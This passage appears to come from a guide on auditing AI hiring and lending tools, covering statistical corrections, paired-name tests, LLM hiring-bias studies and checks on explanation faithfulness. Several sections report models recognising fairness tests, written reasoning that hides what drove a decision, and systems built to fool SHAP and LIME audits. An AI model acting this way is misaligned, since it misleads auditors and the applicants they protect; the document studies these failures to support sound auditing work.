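Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. Holm never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%. This guarantee is weaker, and it requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search, when the auditor will check each flagged group on fresh data. Holm is better when a flag will appear in the report as a finding.

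Every correction for multiple tests makes real disparities harder to find. To keep 80% power at the Bonferroni level for 14 tests, the auditor needs about 1.8 times as many people per group, or roughly 690 instead of 385 to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40%. An auditee could therefore hide a problem by asking for tests on dozens of irrelevant groups, so that no result remains significant after the correction. To prevent this, the audit plan should list the groups to be tested.

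FairTree, Debelak's method of looking for drift in a model's errors, doesn't need a predefined list of groups to check. It tests every recorded characteristic with a Bonferroni correction, splits the cases at the point where the errors differ most, and repeats the search within each part. It also distinguishes bias, where the model consistently scores a group too low or too high, from variance, where its scores for the group are erratic.

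Debelak tested FairTree on simulated essay scores with five characteristics, of which at most one affected the errors. When none did, FairTree raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 4.6% of datasets. An existing tool, SliceLine, detected nothing in these tests at its default setting, and at a more sensitive setting it raised false alarms in 94% of datasets of 100 essays. FairTree was much better at detecting problems that affected larger groups. In datasets of 500 essays where the model's scores for one group were off by a quarter of a point, it detected the problem 91% of the time if the group had 100 members, but only 32% if the group had 50.

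FairTree was less reliable at finding the cause of a problem than at detecting it. In one simulation, the model penalised essays on a particular topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. FairTree always detected a problem but identified the right characteristic only 66% of the time. In a hiring audit, it might similarly attribute a fault to ethnicity when the fault affects one type of job, or the reverse.

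Because FairTree splits on one characteristic at a time, it could also miss the disparity in the example of the women in group C, if the tool's errors followed the same pattern as its pass rates. Neither sex nor group would show a difference on its own, so the search might stop before reaching the combination. In Debelak's test of a combination, the model penalised boys who wrote on one topic. FairTree found this every time, but the penalty also lowered the averages for boys and for that topic. An auditor should therefore still test the most important combinations directly.

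### Judging whether an update reduced a disparity

After an audit finds a gap, the provider may update the tool and claim that the gap has shrunk. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, simulated how often an audit would judge such a claim correctly. They generated 20 histories of a model that its developer updated at fixed intervals, and audited each history 100 times. Each audit compared the updated model with the original on the same people, 1,250 in each of ten periods, and measured the change in the gap between two groups' true positive rates. It declared a reduction or an increase only if the whole 95% interval for that change lay more than half a percentage point below or above zero.

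The interval was calculated in two ways, both of which start by resampling the audit data 10,000 times. The percentile method uses the middle 95% of the resampled results. The basic method flips that interval around the original estimate, which keeps its width but may shift its position.

| | Percentile | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 78 | 376 |
| Wrong verdicts | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 1,919 | 1,581 |
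| Intervals that contained the true change | 92.2% | 84.6% |

The data were identical, so the choice of formula alone gave the basic method nearly 300 more correct verdicts and 40 more wrong ones than the percentile method. Thirteen of the wrong verdicts declared a reduction that had not happened. An auditor who preferred the basic method because it gave more definite answers would get about 10% of them wrong, compared with 4% for the percentile method. However, the percentile method reached no verdict in 96% of audits, even with 12,500 observations in each.

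Part of the problem is that auditors usually measure the size of a gap and ignore its direction. Even if two groups have the same true rate, a sample will show some difference, and differences recorded without a plus or minus sign can't cancel out when averaged. Ceross and Zhu give an example in which the original model has no gap and the update creates one of five points. With 500 suitable people in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original model appears to have a gap of about two points on average, so the estimated increase is about three points instead of five. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this error. The auditor can reduce it by sampling more people in each period, and should report each group's rate before and after the update.

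Those separate rates also show whether anyone is better off. In Ceross and Zhu's example with US census data on employment, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points, but the rate for Black people worsened by 0.56 points. When they weighted the same records to reflect the population, the gap widened by 0.53 points instead.

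## Testing the system with paired inputs

Recorded decisions can show a gap between groups but often not its cause, because the groups may also differ in other ways, such as qualifications and choice of job. In a paired test, the auditor gives the system two inputs that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name. If the results differ consistently across many pairs, the signal is causing the difference. The auditor doesn't need to know any real applicant's group.

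### The experiment on names

The best-known test of this kind examined human employers. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented CVs in response to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002.

The researchers started from CVs that real job seekers had posted online, removed the names, and changed the schools and employers. They used birth certificates to find first names that were much more common among Black or White babies, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people didn't recognise as Black. They answered most adverts with two stronger and two weaker CVs, and gave a Black-sounding name to one of each, chosen at random.

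Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. An applicant with a White-sounding name therefore had to send about 10 applications to get one callback, while an applicant with a Black-sounding name had to send about 15. Employers favoured the White-sounding names for 111 adverts and the Black-sounding names for 46. They treated both equally for the rest, mostly by calling nobody back.

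With stronger CVs, the callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8% for White applicants and from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants. The difference between the two increases is small enough to be due to chance.

### Building the pairs

For the screening tool, the auditor would work as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past applications, which will resemble real applicants better than invented ones, and remove names and contact details.
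2. Choose the signal, and change everything that depends on it. A man's name above "captain of the women's rugby team" doesn't make a convincing male applicant.
3. Pick several names for each group, from the same generation and similar social backgrounds, and check that the names convey the group.
4. Assign names to applications at random, or use every name with every application.
5. Submit the two versions as separate requests with the same settings.
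6. Compare the two results within each pair.

A test needs several names for each group because each name has its own associations. In the newspaper experiment, employers called back 9.6% of applicants named Ebony and 7.9% of those named Emily. Much of the variation between names was probably due to chance, but a test with only those two names would have suggested that employers favoured Black women.

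The check in step 3 matters because a test can't detect a reaction to a signal the system doesn't recognise. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) signalled each applicant's group through the name, memberships and sometimes a language, then asked four language models to identify the group. The models correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants at least 98.5% of the time, but Native American applicants 48% of the time and White applicants 8%.

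Skipping step 4 can create a false gap, as Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) report from part of their own audit in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. A flaw in the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, so with one wording of the instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with White names 3.43. The gap disappeared when each application appeared equally often with each group's names.

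### McNemar's test

Suppose the auditor submits each of 1,000 applications to the screening tool twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

| | Passes with B name | Fails with B name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with A name | 340 | 40 |
| Fails with A name | 20 | 600 |

The tool passes 38% of the applications with an A name and 36% with a B name, a gap of two percentage points. In 940 pairs the name made no difference to the result, so those pairs give no information about which name the tool favours. McNemar's test uses only the 60 discordant pairs, in which the results differed. If the tool favoured neither name, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs favouring one name and c favouring the other, the statistic is:

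χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.7

The p-value is about 0.01, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.5 to 3.5 points. For the 111 and 46 employers in the newspaper experiment, the statistic is 26.9 and the p-value is far below 0.001.

If the same pass rates came from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, the p-value would be about 0.35. Pairing removes the differences between applicants, which are usually much larger than the effect of a name. The auditor needs about 1,140 pairs to have 80% power to detect this gap, compared with about 9,100 people per group without pairing.

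Some software subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against this version because it misses too many real differences. They compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios. The false-alarm rate of the simple formula above exceeded the intended 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never went above 5.4%. Another version, the mid-p test, never exceeded 5% and was almost as powerful, so it is a good choice when there are few discordant pairs. In one of their examples, with seven pairs in one direction and one in the other, the p-value is 0.034 with the simple formula, 0.039 with the mid-p test and 0.077 with the version that subtracts 1.

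### Repeated answers about one CV

Language models can give different answers to the same request, even at a temperature of 0, the setting that minimises randomness. Auditors therefore often submit each CV many times. This gives a better estimate of how the model treats that CV, but it adds little information about other CVs.

Suppose the 1,000 pairs came from only 50 CVs, each submitted 20 times under both names. If two CVs passed only with the A name every time, and one passed only with the B name every time, there would be 40 discordant pairs favouring A and 20 favouring B. McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.01, but the real evidence is two CVs against one, which could easily be due to chance.

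The auditor should treat each CV as one unit, as with several applications from one person, for example by averaging the system's answers for it. Keita and colleagues treated the twelve versions of each CV as one unit.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how often answers change when the input doesn't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an audit in which one clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeat runs. If changing a patient's race altered 9% of that agent's answers, race would probably explain few of those changes. Young and Matthews gave both inputs in each pair the same seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, to make chance differences between the answers less likely.

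### Yes or no, score or ranking

Whether a test detects anything can depend on the form of the answer. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb audited four language models with public weights: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote one baseline CV for each of 14 jobs in India, then made 14 variants of each by removing required qualifications or adding preferred ones. Each model assessed each of the 210 CVs 20 times, for a total of 16,800 evaluations.

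Removing three required qualifications from a CV lowered the score out of 100 that Nemotron gave it for all 14 jobs, but Nemotron shortlisted the CV less often for only two of them. MiniMax shortlisted it less often for five. A test that changes only the name on a CV and compares these models' yes-or-no answers could easily miss bias, because the answers barely changed even when qualifications were missing. An auditor should therefore include some pairs that differ in a relevant way, such as in qualifications, to confirm that the test can detect a difference.

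Scores are more sensitive than yes-or-no answers, but a difference in scores affects a decision only if the scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. The cut-off that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 could correspond to a yes from one model and a no from another. The auditor should report the average scores and also apply the employer's actual cut-off.

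When a model compares candidates side by side, their order can affect the result. All four models picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. For Nemotron and DeepSeek, the stronger CV won less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran found the opposite tendency in other models, which placed the first of four candidates about a tenth of a rank higher on average. That was about twice their largest estimate for any demographic group, though the estimates were too uncertain to say with confidence which effect was larger. If an employer's tool ranks candidates, the auditor should test every order or rotate the names through all positions.

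Roy and colleagues also tested each CV under 80 Indian names, some with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects. They found no statistically significant difference in scores or shortlisting, but individual scores varied widely. With two required qualifications removed from one CV, GPT-OSS scored it 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, which has a protected-group surname, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, which doesn't. The researchers picked such examples after seeing the results, and in others the protected-group name scored higher, so they are evidence of erratic scoring more than of caste bias.

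In a parallel test with 400 first names associated with American racial and ethnic groups, 29 comparisons between groups were significant, all in Nemotron. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's introduction reports "little or no bias" in any of the models, which understates the bias in Nemotron's scores.

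### Small and reversed gaps

Audits of recent language models often find small gaps, and sometimes find gaps that favour groups employers have historically disadvantaged. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the newspaper experiment for 14 models. Each model decided whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, in 24,024 pairs that differed only in whether the applicant's name sounded Black or White. The table gives five of the results.

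| Model | Passed only with White name | Passed only with Black name | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 in favour of White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 in favour of Black names |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16, not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14, not significant |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 193 | 354 | 0.67 in favour of Black names |

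GPT-oss changed its answer in five times as many pairs as Gemma, but the changes nearly cancelled out. The share of answers that change is therefore a poor measure of bias unless the auditor also reports the direction of the changes.

Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black-sounding names, and in seven of them the preference was significant after a Bonferroni correction. None significantly favoured White-sounding names. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected an older bias. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, so their data can't show how older models behaved in general. They also used only one prompt. A preference for Black applicants is still unequal treatment, and an employer using such a model would have to fix it.

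Keita and colleagues seem to contradict the result for women. They gave five models 2,484 CVs, each in male and female versions for six ethnic groups, and asked for a salary estimate. The average estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, whether the models were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. But the two versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns, with the male CVs using words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic".

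A follow-up with 300 CVs tested the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male wording raised the estimates of all four models tested. With the wording held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimates of three models in the recruiter role but only one in the expert role.

One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, estimated $899 more for the male versions in the recruiter role. With the wording held constant, its estimate was $329 lower for the male identity, a difference that could be chance. The same model favoured women by 1.85 percentage points in the study by Gao and colleagues. The wording may therefore explain most of the apparent conflict between the two studies. An auditor who changes several things at once can't tell which one caused the result.

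Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests about job applications, credit files and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For hiring, an equivalence test ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants larger than about a twentieth of a position. For lending and emergency care, the data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported for Asian claimants of charitable aid.

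Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on cases of patients in pain, stating the patient's race and sex or implying them through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing across all the models. Every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid prescriptions were much less precise, and a first study of four models couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

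The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and settings. An auditor should therefore test the exact model, prompt and settings that the deployer uses.

### What changing one signal can miss

**A name can suggest age, class or nationality as well as ethnicity or sex.** A gap between names therefore isn't necessarily a response to ethnicity alone. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for class by comparing each name's callback rate with the high school completion rate among mothers of babies with that name. If employers were reacting to class, names associated with better-educated mothers should have had higher callback rates, but their rates were slightly lower. This is fairly weak evidence because each group had at most nine names. An auditor can get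 stronger evidence by choosing names from each group with similar social backgrounds.

**Some changes produce implausible people.** If the auditor changes an applicant's age from 30 to 60 but leaves eight years of work experience, the tool's output may change because of the missing decades of work rather than the age. Adding 30 years of jobs would fill the gap but also change the applicant's qualifications. In medicine, changing a patient's sex may leave them with a diagnosis they could not have. In situations like these, the auditor can test only the cases in which both versions make sense, and should state how many cases that leaves out.

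**A model may recognise the test.** When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one application under names from different groups, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as tests of fairness or bias. But when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models also ranked them equally every time, and described just as many sets as fairness tests. The equal rankings are therefore not evidence of how the models would treat different groups in ordinary use.

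The researchers disguised the test by combining four applications of different quality and rotating the names among them. Models then described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests. But when the question offered "a test of fairness" as one of five answers, they chose it for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of similar sets with no difference between groups. Listing that answer evidently led models to choose it. For the screening tool, the auditor can submit the two versions days apart, among ordinary applications.

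**Proxies can still produce unequal outcomes.** Suppose the tool doesn't use names but passes 40% of applicants from most postcodes and 20% from a few outlying ones. If 10% of group A and 60% of group B live in the outlying postcodes, the tool passes 38% of A and 28% of B. A paired test of names would find no discordant pairs, because both versions of each application have the same postcode.

The newspaper experiment assigned addresses at random, and employers called back more applicants from wealthier, better-educated or Whiter neighbourhoods, whatever their names. In a real labour market, people of different races tend to live in different places, so this preference would widen the racial gap in callbacks beyond the effect of names.

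Head and Metaxa's lecture describes a similar problem in American healthcare. A widely used algorithm gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less ill, because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. Researchers discovered this from health records. Changing only the race on a patient's file would not have revealed the problem, because the costs would have stayed the same.

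The auditor can also test a suspected proxy, such as postcode, by changing only that input. To estimate how much postcode contributes to the gap between groups, the auditor needs to know how many people from each group live in each area.

### When to use paired tests

A paired test is the better choice when nobody has recorded applicants' groups, when the tool isn't yet in use, or when the auditor wants to know whether the tool reacts to a particular signal. It also helps with small groups. Only 100 people from group C applied, but the auditor can put names typical of group C on 1,000 applications.

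The auditor still needs recorded decisions to compare selection and error rates between real groups. Those rates include the effects of proxies and of recruiters' choices. An audit of a hiring tool should normally use both paired inputs and recorded decisions, because the results of one can suggest an explanation for the results of the other.

| Paired test | Recorded decisions | Likely explanations | What to check next |
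|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Gap in the same direction | The tool reacts to the signal, perhaps along with other causes | Whether the gap in the records is larger than the signal alone would produce |
| Gap | No gap | Another difference between the groups offsets the reaction, or real applications carry a weaker signal | Pass rates among applicants with similar qualifications |
| No gap | Gap | Proxies, biased labels, or real differences in jobs and qualifications | Postcodes and other inputs, one at a time |
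| No gap | No gap | Any gap is too small for either method to detect, or opposite gaps cancel out | The smallest gap each method could have detected, and results for each type of job |

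## Checking whether explanations are accurate and usable

Suppose the screening tool rejects an applicant and the employer tells her the main reason was her lack of experience. The auditor has to check that the explanation is faithful, meaning that her experience really was the main factor in her score. The auditor also has to check that people can use the explanation, for example to notice that the software missed one of her jobs.

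### How explanations divide the credit

Many feature attributions use Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players who worked together. SHAP, the most widely used software of this kind, calculates or estimates these values for each decision.

Suppose an applicant with six years of experience and a certificate scores 0.80. The auditor compares her with a baseline applicant who has two years of experience, no certificate and a score of 0.30. Six years of experience alone would raise the baseline score to 0.50, and the certificate alone to 0.40. The credit for each input depends on which change comes first, so the method averages that credit over both orders.

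| Order of changes | Credit to experience | Credit to certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Certificate first | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The credits add up to 0.50, the whole difference between the two scores. On their own, the two inputs would add a total of only 0.30. The other 0.20 comes from having both, and the method splits it equally between them.

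For m inputs, the credit for input i is:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)!/m! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. Twenty inputs allow more than a million combinations of applicant and baseline values, so software often estimates the credits from a sample.

The credits depend heavily on the baseline.

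| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Credit to experience | Credit to certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, no certificate | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Two years, certificate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Six years, no certificate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average over the first two | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Every row is a correct calculation about the same applicant and the same tool. A provider could therefore hide an embarrassing input by choosing a suitable baseline. If the tool marks people down for career breaks, and both the applicant and the baseline applicant had one, the explanation will show no effect from the career break. The auditor should choose the baseline before seeing any explanations and state it in the report.

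LIME, the other well-known attribution method, makes many random variations of one application and runs the tool on them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the variations closest to the original. The formula might show that each extra year of experience adds about 0.05 to the score for applications similar to this one. Because the variations are random, two runs on the same application can give different explanations.

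A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With a cut-off of 0.5, the baseline applicant would have passed with six years of experience, but not with the certificate alone. This is easier to act on than a list of credits. But many different changes would usually work, and someone has to choose which one to mention.

Language models now write explanations too. Some turn another model's attributions into prose. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a 22-year-old loan applicant. A plain description only repeated the attribution for the size of the loan, +0.13. A narrative version explained that the size of the loan counted against her, while her age, renting and being female counted in her favour. Other language models make the decision themselves and also write the reasons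 for it.

### Six tests of faithfulness

| Test | What the auditor does | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited inputs | Replaces them with baseline values and rescores | The score hardly changes |
| Keep only the cited inputs | Replaces everything else with baseline values | The score moves far from the original |
| Randomise the model | Scrambles the model's learned weights and generates the explanation again | The explanation stays much the same |
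| Perturb the input slightly | Makes a trivial change to the application | The score stays the same but the reasons change |
| Compare methods | Explains the same decision in two or more ways | The methods give different main reasons, or opposite directions |
| Apply the suggested counterfactual | Makes the suggested change and reruns the tool | The decision stays the same |

Removing some inputs, or keeping only some, can create applications unlike any in the tool's training data, such as one with ten years of experience and no jobs. The score may then change because the application is unusual. ROAR, a method from 2019, avoids this by removing the inputs from the training data and retraining the model, but the auditor is then testing a different model.

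Removing an input can also fail to reveal its influence if it affects the result through another input. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from 32,581 loan applications. A record of previous default ranked only sixteenth of the model's 17 inputs. They attribute this to another input, the lender's own loan grade, which already reflected past defaults. An explanation that left out defaults would describe the model accurately but be misleading about the decision. If another program works out each applicant's "relevant experience" for the screening tool, the auditor should change the CV itself and rerun both programs.

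One way to check an explanation method is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanations change. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), applying it to methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a model. Some methods produced much the same picture after the weights were scrambled. Those pictures mostly traced the outlines in the image and revealed little about the model. Passing this test only shows that an explanation depends on the model in some way, so researchers went on to develop more demanding measures of faithfulness, but found that those measures often disagreed with one another.

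**Perturbing the input.** If a trivial change to the input makes the model's score jump, a changed explanation may be accurate, and the fault lies in the model. Pratama and Tseng found that changing the inputs by about 1% moved their model's predicted risk of default by 7.8 percentage points on average, and by up to 33. So the auditor should record the scores as well as the explanations.

Pratama and Tseng found that income raised the predicted risk for about half of the applicants they examined and lowered it for the rest, which they treat as a sign of instability. It may not be, because any input that helps people above the average and hurts people below it would show the same pattern. A fairer test is whether income's effect reverses for one applicant after a trivial change.

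In the same study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs but only one of their top three. Owning a home, which LIME ranked first, was eleventh under SHAP. The researchers had averaged the two rankings to get a more reliable one, but concluded that the average did not represent a consensus.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose experience stops adding to an applicant's score after five years. SHAP could still give an applicant with six years of experience a large credit for it, because it compares her with someone who has two years. LIME would give experience little weight, because a few months more or less would not change her score. The auditor should investigate a disagreement before treating it as an error. Agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, since both methods can miss the same thing.

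**Applying the counterfactual.** As with paired tests, the auditor should test the suggested change on the live version of the tool and adjust any other details that would change with it. If the suggestion is to gain more experience, for example, the auditor should also raise the applicant's age. A suggestion can pass this test and still be useless if the applicant can't follow it or if the provider updates the tool before she reapplies.

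### How a provider can fool LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP work by running the system on artificial cases, many of which look unlike real people. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest provider could exploit this. The provider trains a detector to recognise artificial cases, so that the system can apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to real people. Because LIME and SHAP mostly test the harmless rule, they can attribute the system's decisions to an innocent input.

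To catch this, the auditor can build test cases from real applications, for example by pairing past applicants who differ in only one or two inputs. The auditor can also check the explanations against the decision log. If the explanations attribute every decision to experience, but equally experienced applicants from two postcodes pass at very different rates, the explanations are incomplete.

The baseline example above shows that several explanations can be technically correct, so a provider can choose the one that is hardest to contest and may not need to deceive anyone. The auditor should therefore also choose the explanation method and its settings.

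### When the tests disagree

Suppose an applicant has a forklift certificate, an older licence that the tool treats as equivalent, and six years of experience. The tool gives everyone 0.10, adds 0.50 for the certificate, the licence or both, and adds 0.30 for the experience, so she scores 0.90. One explanation of her score cites the certificate and another cites the experience.

| | Explanation cites the certificate | Explanation cites the experience |
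|---|---|---|
| Score after removing the cited input | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Score with only the cited input | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The explanation that cites experience does better on the removal test, because the licence makes up for a missing certificate. On the keep-only test, the explanation that cites the certificate does better, because the certificate alone gets her closer to her actual score than experience alone does.

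A third test, infidelity, measures how well the credits predict changes in the score when the inputs change, using the average squared error of those predictions. In the earlier example, the credit for experience was 0.30, but removing experience would lower the score by 0.40, from 0.80 to 0.40. Because inputs interact, Shapley values can fail this test even when the software has calculated them correctly.

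Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that each test checks whether a claim about the model is true, but that an explanation such as "experience: 0.30" doesn't specify which claim it makes. It could mean that the score depended on experience, that experience was nearly enough to produce the score by itself, or that removing experience would lower the score by 0.30.

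Each test therefore involves choosing which altered cases to compare with the original, which results count as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues propose that auditors justify these choices by the explanation's form, its purpose and the rules that apply to it.

They try this on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give rejected borrowers. The procedure compares the borrower with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in scores among the inputs, and reports the inputs that contribute most. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a very favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval line, because a borrower needs to know why she fell short of approval, and comparing her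 with an ideal customer doesn't show that.

It can be hard to decide how an explanation should treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to a borrower's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would give the borrower no reason to check it.

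Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss factors that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open. Their approach makes an auditor state what is being tested and why, but it doesn't always identify a best option. For the screening tool, removal is a sensible first test if applicants will use the reasons to check their files. The auditor should also remove pairs of inputs, to catch cases like the certificate and the licence.

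### When a language model turns attributions into prose

A language model can introduce errors when it turns attributions into prose. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks. Membership requires that every factor in the text was supplied to the language model. Direction requires the text to state correctly whether each factor raised or lowered the risk. Coverage requires the text to include the most important factor.

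They applied these checks to one applicant, who had asked to borrow $92,000 on an income of $92,000. The credit model estimated a 94% risk of default, and a small language model, phi-2, wrote the explanation, which failed all three checks. It gave the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture as reasons for the high risk, although the attributions showed that all three had lowered it. Age was not among the four main factors supplied, and the explanation omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. This single case with a weak model shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

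In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026), five language models explained 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants, using the three most important inputs for each prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether an input counted for or against the person 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 71.2% of the time. In 86% of these direction errors, the model presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the bad outcome. Such errors are hard to spot because they sound reasonable.

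The errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o-mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men were in this range, so the model stated the direction of the most important input correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. Changing the protected characteristic in the prompt made little difference to errors like these, because they came from the other inputs.

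More accurate models could still give applicants of different races different explanations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could see law school applicants' race, it assured 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that protected characteristics such as race had played no part. Because responses were limited to 250 words, these assurances left less room for the explanation. Non-white applicants' explanations covered 14.7% of the less important inputs when the model could see their race, and 28.0% when it couldn't.

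Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend that auditors generate each explanation three times, once with the protected characteristic, once without it, and once with a different value in its place. Comparing the three shows whether a difference comes from the characteristic or from other inputs.

Automatic checking can remove many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) describe a system in which one language model writes the explanation and another extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from it. A simple program compares these with the attributions and sends any errors back for correction. The best combination, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, cut the number of unfaithful explanations by 90% in three rounds. But He and Martens assume that the attributions are right. If SHAP's attributions misrepresent the model, the checker will approve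 explanations that repeat the error.

### When the model explains its own decision

If a language model both screens a CV and writes the reasons for the decision, there may be no feature attributions to compare those reasons with. In that case, the auditor has to change the CV and see whether the stated reasons account for any change in the decision.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that hiring models favoured Black and female candidates when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. Interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or sex, although the prompts told the models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the difference.

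Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such hidden factors:

1. A language model reads a few applications and lists factors that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasises the factor and one that plays it down or removes it.
3. The audited model decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
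4. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, checks whether the changed decisions favour one version.
5. The method flags the factor if the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants who mentioned a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair of applications, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one version and acceptable in the other. The hidden effects in hiring ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, and those involving sex or race all favoured women or Black applicants. About a third of the flagged effects across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so an auditor should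 confirm each effect on new applications.

Another test is to edit the reasoning itself. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, let the agent continue, and compared its final answer with the original. The answer stayed essentially the same in 77% of 30 audited cases. By subject, it stayed the same in 92% of cases for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics.

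Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning didn't affect the outcome. But an agent that corrects a false statement is behaving sensibly, and its original reasoning may still have affected the outcome. The figures also need confirmation, because rates of 92%, 96% and 20% can't all come from 30 cases. For a hiring model, an auditor could change "two years of experience" to "six years" in the reasoning and see whether the decision changes to match. If it doesn't, the auditor should read the later steps to find out whether the model corrected the change or ignored it.

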